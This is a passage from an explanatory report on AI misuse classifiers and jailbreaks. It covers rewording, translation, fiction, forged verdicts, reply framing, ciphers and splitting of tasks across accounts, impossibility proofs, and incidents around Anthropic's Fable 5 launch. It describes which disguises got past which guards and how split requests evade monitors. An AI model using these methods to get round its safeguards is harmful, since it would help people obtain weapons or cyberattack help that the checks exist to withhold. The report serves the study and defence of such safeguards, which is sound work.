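The table also leaves out the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for the cascade of two classifiers. From the bounty, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no single attack on the cascade matched the detail of an unguarded model's answers on all eight questions. That standard is harder for an attacker to meet than the one they used for the other systems, which was half that level of detail.

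### How long the UK AI Security Institute needed

Independent experts can measure how long it takes them to defeat a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has done this for several companies' systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

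The institute compares how long an expert took to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to comply with most of a set of forbidden requests for help with biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, and compliance alone doesn't show that a novice could use the answers.

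Seven hours is much less than the 27 to 100 hours reported in Anthropic's bounties. The institute doesn't name the two systems, so the figures may be for different safeguards. Its testers have examined more than 30 advanced models, and they build their own tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes them using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one system until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

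Safeguards are strongest where companies have concentrated their efforts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's red-teaming, the speaker says that breaking a model on less well-defended subjects took about 10 minutes, far less than on the best-defended ones. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

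In 2026 the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

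How long an expert takes to jailbreak a model depends on the expert, so comparing companies requires a common procedure. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while its testers found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. As with a bounty, this result doesn't prove that no such jailbreak exists.

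## Rephrasing, disguise and splitting of requests

Most jailbreaks keep the forbidden question and change how it is presented. An attacker may reword it, translate it, put it in a story, write it in code or break it into parts.

### Why a new wording can get through

People can ask the same question in more ways than a classifier's training examples can cover, and the classifier's scores are less reliable for wordings unlike any of those examples.

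Suppose a classifier flags scores above 2, and its scores for different wordings of one forbidden question follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The average wording is well above the threshold, but about 2.3% of wordings fall below it. An attacker who tries 100 unrelated wordings then has a good chance of finding one that passes:

1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If better training reduced the standard deviation to 1 without changing the average, only 0.135% of wordings would pass, and the attacker's chance would drop to about 13%. Testing each request in only one wording gives almost no information about this spread. Real wordings also resemble each other, so 100 attempts usually give the attacker a lower chance of success than 100 independent ones would.

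Some experiments test whether changing the wording changes a classifier's verdict. Others test whether it gets a model with no classifier to stop refusing. Only the classifier experiments measure how well the last line of defence works, but the refusal experiments show how much harmful content it will have to stop.

### Guard models and paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether six downloadable guard models gave the same label to every version of a reply paraphrased by a small language model. Each guard scores a reply's safety from 0 to 1 and labels it unsafe below 0.5. One guard gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", although both are refusals.

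| Guard's score for the original reply | Replies that changed label under at least one paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe (0.75 or more) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| In between | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | 36% to 75% |

The ranges cover the six guards. The imbalance favours attackers, because replies confidently rated safe were almost never rated unsafe when paraphrased, while those confidently rated unsafe often had a paraphrase that passed. The figures for unsafe replies are uncertain, though. Values such as exactly 50% and 75% suggest there were few such replies. The same small model also wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some may have been milder than the originals.

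*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found that rewording had a much smaller effect. The study tested 19 guards that decide whether an agent's next tool call is safe, and reworded only the user's request. For general-purpose models used as guards, the share of verdicts that changed was at most 1.4 percentage points higher after English rewording than after adding a few stray spaces. For four guards built specially for agents, the difference was 1.3 to 3.5 points.

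The two studies don't really conflict, because they measured different things. Pinneri and Louizos counted a reply if any of its paraphrases changed the label, whereas Demirkiran and Ernstberger averaged over all verdicts. The stricter count better reflects an attacker who can keep trying, since one success is enough. The agent guards also had an easier task, because the tool call was visible and did not change.

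### Translation

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also translated the requests into five languages. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed verdicts more often than stray spaces did, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. For Amharic, the average difference was 4.4 points. Verdicts changed more often in rarer languages.

Which errors increased tended to depend on the guard's size. The smallest guards missed more attacks, and one with 9 billion parameters lost 7.4 points of recall in Amharic. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless calls, by up to 5 points. The strongest commercial models changed by about one point at most. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts when the request was removed. Translating the request therefore doesn't affect it, but a guard that ignores the request can't check a call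 against what the user authorised.

Some effects are much larger than the averages. When one instruction was translated into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 92% of steps, up from 12%. These were ordinary requests from legitimate users, so a shop with Turkish-speaking staff could find its agent blocked for a reason that English tests would not reveal.

### The same disguises tried on several systems

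In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent identical attacks to several checks. One was Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for questions the developer sets in advance. Five were general language models acting as judges, two from OpenAI's GPT family and three from the Chinese GLM family. The others were the guard models Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, which were tested only on some tasks.

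The table shows how many harmful requests got through after a disguise, out of those that a judge had flagged when they were undisguised.

| Change to the request | Jev | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the judge to ignore its task, or claiming a good reason | 0–1% | 0–6% |
| Adding a forged verdict from an earlier check | 0% | 2–9% |
| Translating into Chinese | 8–14% | 8–14% |
| Padding with up to 16,000 tokens of harmless text | 0–5% | 0–5% |
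| Asking only why someone might do it | 9% | 15–56% |

For translation and padding, the ranges cover all six judges together. Many of the small figures are weak evidence, because decisions sometimes changed even when Li and colleagues sent the same undisguised requests again. Jev changed 1% of its decisions and the language models changed 5% to 9%, so a 6% success rate against a language model may be mostly noise. The padding test is also weaker than it looks, because the requests chosen as borderline cases turned out not to be borderline.

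The highest figure, 56% for GPT-6 Astra, isn't clearly a failure. A request about motives alone may deserve an answer, and Li and colleagues didn't check whether the assistant would also have given the method. Jev's decisions seem to depend on the harmful topic in the message, while the language models' decisions depend on the answer requested. Jev's strictness also led it to flag 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the others.

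Jev missed 9% of requests in which digits replaced letters, 10% of those written in a standard computer encoding, and none of those that used look-alike letters from other alphabets.

Text addressed to the classifier worked much better when the judgement was harder. Li and colleagues repeated the test on phishing emails, which have no single telltale feature. Two forged verdicts together got 29% of previously flagged emails past Jev, 33% past GPT-6 Astra and 8% to 11% past the GLM models. A false claim that the email was a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had previously caught. A similar claim made Prompt Guard 2 flag more, probably because Meta trained it to treat comments about the input as a sign of attack. A guard's resistance to one kind of disguise is therefore poor evidence about another task or another guard.

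Errors in preparing such tests can also distort their results. In Li and colleagues' first run, the model that translated the requests into Chinese silently refused 43% of them. This made Jev look far more robust than the language models, but the difference disappeared once every request had been translated.

Fiction seems to be a more effective disguise than most of these. Google's selected probe, for example, missed far more cyberattack requests written as stories than plain ones. A story replaces the usual vocabulary and makes the request's purpose seem innocent.

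### Framing the reply

An attacker can also influence how the model words its answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a fixed sentence or two before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, without changing the original text, and compared the verdicts of eight automatic judges.

Putting a short refusal before a harmful reply made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Presenting the reply as course material changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's, and repeating the check didn't help, since 11.9% changed on all three repeats. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard never changed more than 1.2%, which was within its normal variation. A keyword detector did worst, flagging every refusal as harmful when it followed a sentence promising the requested information.

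Judges like these also grade jailbreak tests, where the same framing could hide a successful attack.

### What an exchange classifier catches

In scattered requests, the attacker spreads pieces of a question through a long harmless text, such as a program, and has the model put them together. In coded substitutions, the attacker's prompt gives dangerous things innocent names, and the model's reply uses only those names. Cunningham and colleagues found that both could defeat Anthropic's older pair of input and output classifiers. An exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, works better against some disguises than others.

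| Disguise | Does reading the whole exchange help? |
|---|---|
| Coded substitution | Yes, because the prompt explains the code |
| Request scattered through a longer text | Often, because the model tends to reassemble the request as it replies |
| Fiction | Partly, because the reply shows whether the story contains usable instructions |
| Translation or altered characters | Only if the classifier can read that language or spelling |
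| Text addressed to the classifier | No, because the classifier has to read it |
| Parts sent in separate conversations | No, because no exchange contains the whole request |

Cunningham and colleagues report the benefit for coded substitutions and scattered requests. The other conclusions are inferences from what the classifier can read. Their red-teaming found a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities, which fits this explanation, but they did not break the counts down by type of disguise.

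Some encodings are standard and don't depend on the prompt, so a classifier that has learned one can recognise a harmful reply written in it without seeing the request.

### Rewording and the model's own refusals

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested small models without any classifiers. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a question nine times and answer it the tenth. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 forbidden questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random and was asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

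Angell and colleagues then had another model write 25 paraphrases of each question, without jailbreak tricks. For a subset of 100 questions, they compared each original wording with the paraphrase most likely to get a harmful answer.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer in 100 tries, original wording | Same, worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

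Finding the worst paraphrase by brute force would have taken a vast number of samples, because some harmful answers are extremely rare. The researchers instead altered a copy of the model so that it refused less, sampled answers from the copy, and corrected for the change:

probability of a harmful answer ≈ average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here x is an answer from the altered copy, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model gives that answer with probability p(x), and the altered copy gives it with probability q(x). If the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to produce an answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. For one question, a paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%.

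An outside attacker without the model's weights can't do this calculation, and would need up to 2,500 tries per question to cover all 25 paraphrases. The models are also small by current standards. The 61% therefore measures how uneven refusals can be, not how often a classifier would have stopped the answers.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found smaller effects on larger models. They put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original English, an English paraphrase, Chinese, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Each model answered each version of each request once, with almost no randomness.

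No single form of request was the most dangerous for every model. Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 13.5%, while indirect questions lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 18.9% to 6.8%. Different requests succeeded in different forms, so the share that succeeded in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share that succeeded in the most effective single form. Extra wordings still helped much less than independent attempts would have. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of requests succeeded at least once, compared with the 26% to 58% expected if the forms had been independent.

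Rewording also affected legitimate users. Of the harmless requests that a model answered in their original form, it refused between 6% and 18% in another form.

### What disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that scattered the request and obscured the reply. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without an attack, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about 15% under the second.

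Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, after *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which measured it mostly on mathematics. One attack lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the hardest problems by more than 80%. A would-be poisoner who gets past a classifier this way may get a wrong procedure, and may not be able to tell.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the stronger models were better at decoding. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions of fact. In a preliminary test on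 a longer agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to comply with any request lost about 40%, so disguising a request may still reduce performance considerably on complicated work.

The accuracy a model loses when a request is disguised matters only if the disguise gets past the classifier. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology questions and found that most almost never evaded Anthropic's latest classifier. Some elaborate ciphers evaded it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. However, the strongest automated attack they tested usually evaded the classifier and barely reduced accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on disguises making a model's answers much worse.

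### Splitting a task into parts

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into questions that are each harmless. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov and colleagues, 2023) calls this mosaic prompting, because the user combines permissible answers into something a filter would have blocked. No check on a single answer can prevent this attack without also blocking people who want that answer for another reason.

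*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who uses a weak model without safeguards alongside a strong model that has them. The weak model divides up the task, the strong model answers each part, and the weak model combines the answers. In one example, people seeking remote jobs under false identities ask separately for cover letters and for help with interview questions.

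If all the parts of a split request appear in one conversation, a monitor has a good chance of detecting the attack. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitoring set-ups on simulated conversations with agents. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks, which means they would score a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time.

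A circuit breaker also has to act at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues define a window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one simulated conversation, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would have stopped harmless work, and a flag at message 71 would have been too late. All 17 set-ups did poorly on split tasks when a flag counted only if it was the first and fell inside the window. The researchers allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, far more than a live service could tolerate.

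Attackers can avoid such monitors by using several accounts. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different part of a task. They may belong to one attacker or to three strangers, and if the requests look the same in both cases, the service has to treat both cases the same way. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any defence limited to the requests and the visible links between them. Understanding the requests better doesn't help, because the service still can't tell who receives the answers.

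They tested the idea on 91 tasks with about four parts each, and on 11,393 legitimate requests for the same parts. A defence could block at most 1% of those legitimate requests. If it can't tell an attacker's request from a legitimate one, it also blocks only 1% of the attacker's, and all four parts get through with probability

0.99⁴ ≈ 96%

All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests. On types of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

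The proof has one favourable case, in which legitimate users who ask for these parts have established accounts and attackers have new ones. The service can then be stricter with new accounts. This works only if attackers get only one attempt. If they can retry and learn which requests the service blocks, their success rate approaches 100%.

Sun and colleagues chose only tasks in which no single part reveals the purpose, so these results apply only to tasks of that kind. Splitting should help less with making a nerve agent, because a classifier can recognise some of the steps individually. The attacker must also know how to divide the task and assemble the results, or have a model that can, which limits how much splitting helps a novice.

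### Limits in principle

Glukhov and colleagues argue that filtering by meaning can be undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Their argument assumes a model that follows instructions well enough to encrypt its answers. A filter without the key then can't determine what a reply means.

This rules out a perfect filter, but an operator doesn't need one. A service can refuse anything its classifier can't read, as Anthropic's input classifier does with ciphers. Refusing them also blocks some harmless uses, such as puzzles and programming exercises.

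This policy doesn't avoid the limit proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), because the hidden message used in the proof looks like ordinary text. The paper proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can detect every harmful prompt. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computing to open. In the standard design, opening it means squaring a number repeatedly, and each step needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed it up.

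1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally picks at random among plausible words. The attacker uses the digits of the puzzle to make those choices, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The model recovers the digits from the words, opens the puzzle and follows the request.
4. The filter doesn't have enough time to open the puzzle, and without opening it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

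The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that harmless prompts vary widely, and that the filter can't see inside the model. It also needs a model built to look for such puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but point out that attacks in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone used them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum contract flaw that people had considered theoretical.

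Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. The proof assumes a measure of harm that the filter can't consult. That assumption is much more realistic for a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later than for a poison recipe, which a chemist can recognise. They say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

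In practice, a filter may be unable to decode a cipher that the model it guards can read. Zhu and colleagues found ciphers that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode and Claude Haiku 4.5 could not, and Anthropic fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 as the second stage of a cascade that guarded the larger Claude Opus 4. A classifier can learn to flag a cipher it can't decode, but only if it recognises that the text contains one.

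One reply to these arguments is that an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. If a jailbreak takes an expert weeks and makes the model's answers worse, most people who want to misuse the model will fail or look elsewhere. The impossibility proofs don't show how much effort an attack on a real system takes.

Another response is to give the filter access to the model's internals, as a probe has, so that it can use the model's own understanding of a disguised request. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires such access, and their proofs don't cover filters that have it. But a simple probe may still fail to pick out the relevant information, as Google's misses on stories show.

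### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos tried to make guard models more consistent by training them on paraphrases. For each set of paraphrases, the procedure chooses a target score p̂ and penalises the guard by the average distance of its scores from that target:

loss = (1/n) × (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|)

Suppose a guard gives five versions of a harmful reply safety scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.38, because the guard scored two versions much too high. Training towards the mean would raise the low scores, which were right. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target score by checking which way the scores are skewed. When a few scores are much higher than the rest, as here, they use the 25th percentile, which is 0.1 in this example.

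Training towards the mean made the guards more consistent, but partly by making them label nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell. With the skew-based target, label changes fell by about 58% on average and accuracy rose by about 2.5%. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the average rate of label changes across the three score groups fell from 44.5% to 24.7%.

Results on unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, were mixed. After training, Llama Guard 3 changed 37% of its confidently unsafe verdicts, down from 58%, but 10% of its confidently safe ones, up from 6.5%. The method also uses no labels, so if most paraphrases of a harmful reply fool the guard, training will make it consistently wrong. Labelled rewordings, such as those in Anthropic's training data, avoid this problem.

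### Normalised text and narrower instructions

Normalising text can undo disguises that alter characters, but not those that use a new metaphor or a story, because these are written in ordinary characters.

For a judge that follows written instructions, better instructions can help more. Zhou, Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter grading prompt that told it to ignore tone and framing and assess only usable harmful content. A preceding refusal then changed 1.7% of verdicts, down from 19.9%. The original prompt had already warned about this trick, so a warning alone wasn't enough. For forged verdicts, Li and colleagues instead recommend that a service never present attacker-writable fields to the judge as trusted information.

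### Retraining on new attacks

Rapid retraining works against attacks that somebody has found. When Anthropic split attacks by date and trained on the earlier ones, the later ones succeeded far less often, though false alarms also rose. Zhu and colleagues also found that most of their 28 jailbreaks, which came mostly from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, now hardly ever work on the latest classifier.

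Retraining can't remove the underlying problem, because the new training set is also finite, but it does shorten how long each discovered jailbreak works. This helps most against attackers who copy published jailbreaks and least against those who find their own and keep them secret.

### Judging accounts over time

An attacker who needs many attempts also leaves many flags. If a classifier catches 95% of an attacker's attempts, and each attempt is independent, the attacker will trigger an average of 19 flags before one gets through. An honest user whose requests are flagged 0.05% of the time would need about 38,000 requests to collect as many. If the service suspends an account after five flags, the attacker's chance of a success before then is

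1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

With ten accounts that the service can't link to each other, the chance rises to 92%. How well this remedy works therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to get another account.

Sun and colleagues conclude that defences against split tasks must rely on more than the requests, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. An operator could require proof of identity for sensitive subjects or limit what new accounts can do. Both measures would burden students, people without suitable documents, and anyone with a good reason to ask privately.

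## Failures and costs in live services

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave a small group of vetted security partners Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Claude Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests instead, and users were notified when this happened. Unusually detailed public records from the following months document the failures and drawbacks of such checks.

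### False alarms at launch

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That figure averages over all kinds of use, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists encountered one. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because the new model could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It therefore sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

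Outside testers saw the effect immediately. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Mowshowitz's review in his AI newsletter, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

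Much of this was deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag many requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only material in the margin, and an attacker has to get much further to obtain anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

### A safeguard that users could not see

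Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models also describes safeguards against requests that would help somebody build a leading language model. They cover subjects such as AI chip design and systems for training a model across many computers. Anthropic said it was worried that Claude would speed up other developers who might not take similar precautions.

At launch, Anthropic said that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", according to a commenter who quoted the original text in the Hacker News thread *System Card*. Two days later, Anthropic changed these safeguards to trigger a fallback to an Opus model, like the others.

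Because the safeguards were hidden, competitors couldn't tell when to reword a request, but honest users were misled, as they are by a silent fallback. Making the safeguards visible can cause more false alarms, because people can then find the filter's boundary and the operator may have to widen the filter in response.

### How a jailbreak led to export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

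Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

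Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, Amazon itself reportedly gave the report to the administration, and the White House worried about China's access to the model.

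Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the output in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. But the comparison covers only that output, not what the technique might have extracted from better-defended software. Anthropic also had an incentive to make the jailbreak look minor.

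Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they need, and how easy they are to find. It is drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It would probably score high on the third, since asking a model to fix a codebase takes little skill. The government and Anthropic could therefore reasonably disagree about how alarming the jailbreak was.

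### What "over 99%" measures

To restore access to the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The 99% figure applies only to that one technique. Anthropic built the classifier to stop it, so a high score was to be expected. The figure doesn't measure recall on cyber misuse in general or on new wordings, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts or variations it tested. Better evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that had imposed the controls. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

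Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no number. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing harmful from harmless requests more accurately and how much came from flagging more requests overall.

### Narrower filters over the summer

Anthropic then spent the summer reducing false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

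Those subjects are hard to divide into safe and unsafe questions. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every question about isolating toxins would have blocked that research. The company reports that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no recall figure to accompany the 85%.

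On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also repeats the 85% figure for biology, which probably refers to the August improvement, not a second one. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

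*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post on the release, reports that Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Writing exploits or testing systems by attacking them still triggers a fallback. So less than three months after the model was taken off the market because of a jailbreak for finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic allowed most of what that jailbreak had unlocked.

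### The gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights, any real difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. paddo reproduces Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and programming graphics chips.

| Model | Score | Points below Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
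| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 8.6 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 18.9 |

Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1, a drop of about 8%. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. Cybersecurity is not among the subjects listed, so these interventions look like false alarms.

The gap amounts to between three and four tasks out of 66. Each score has a standard error of about two points, and if the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

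√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

A gap of 5.1 points is a little less than twice that, so chance could explain part of it. The footnote also refers to "earlier, less precise" safeguards, which suggests that the released version loses less performance than the table implies. But an average of 5 points understates the effect on a person whose task is flagged, who gets a weaker model for the whole task. The tasks are also unusually technical, and somebody drafting letters would probably see no difference.

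### Attacks that succeeded through the fallback

A fallback model has to withstand the requests that the classifier flagged as most suspicious. For the 5.1 release, Anthropic ran its agent attack tests with the live safeguards on, so flagged requests went to weaker models, as they would for a customer. paddo quotes the results.

In one coding test, an automated attacker sent requests to Fable 5.1, but a fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of them. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A stronger attacker succeeded only against fallback models, which answered 64% of its requests, and failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. When the agent was operating a computer, 21 of 29 successful attacks were against a fallback model.

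These counts show that most of the damage occurred on the route meant for dangerous traffic. They may make Fable 5.1 look more robust than it is, because the classifier had already removed the requests most likely to cause trouble. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, since the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

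The fallback did no harm, however, on a separate benchmark of planted instructions, where it occurred in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs and 60% of Fable 5's. In 74 hours and 6,500 requests, Trajectory Labs failed to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It got four by adding a second, weaker model, much like the attackers who split a task between a guarded model and an unguarded one.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

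In the largest known failure of Anthropic's safeguards, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from people it pays, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate their answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Vendors vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped somebody seeking help with known chemical or biological weapons.

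A flag intended for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so none of the flagged traffic reached a reviewer. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened, and it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message a person had sent.

| Transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 rated high-risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
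| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is probably right, but the review could have missed a malicious red-teamer. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would look like everyone else's in the red-teaming group, where staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If five of the 378 had come from a malicious person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. The review also depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having flagged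 the right transcripts.

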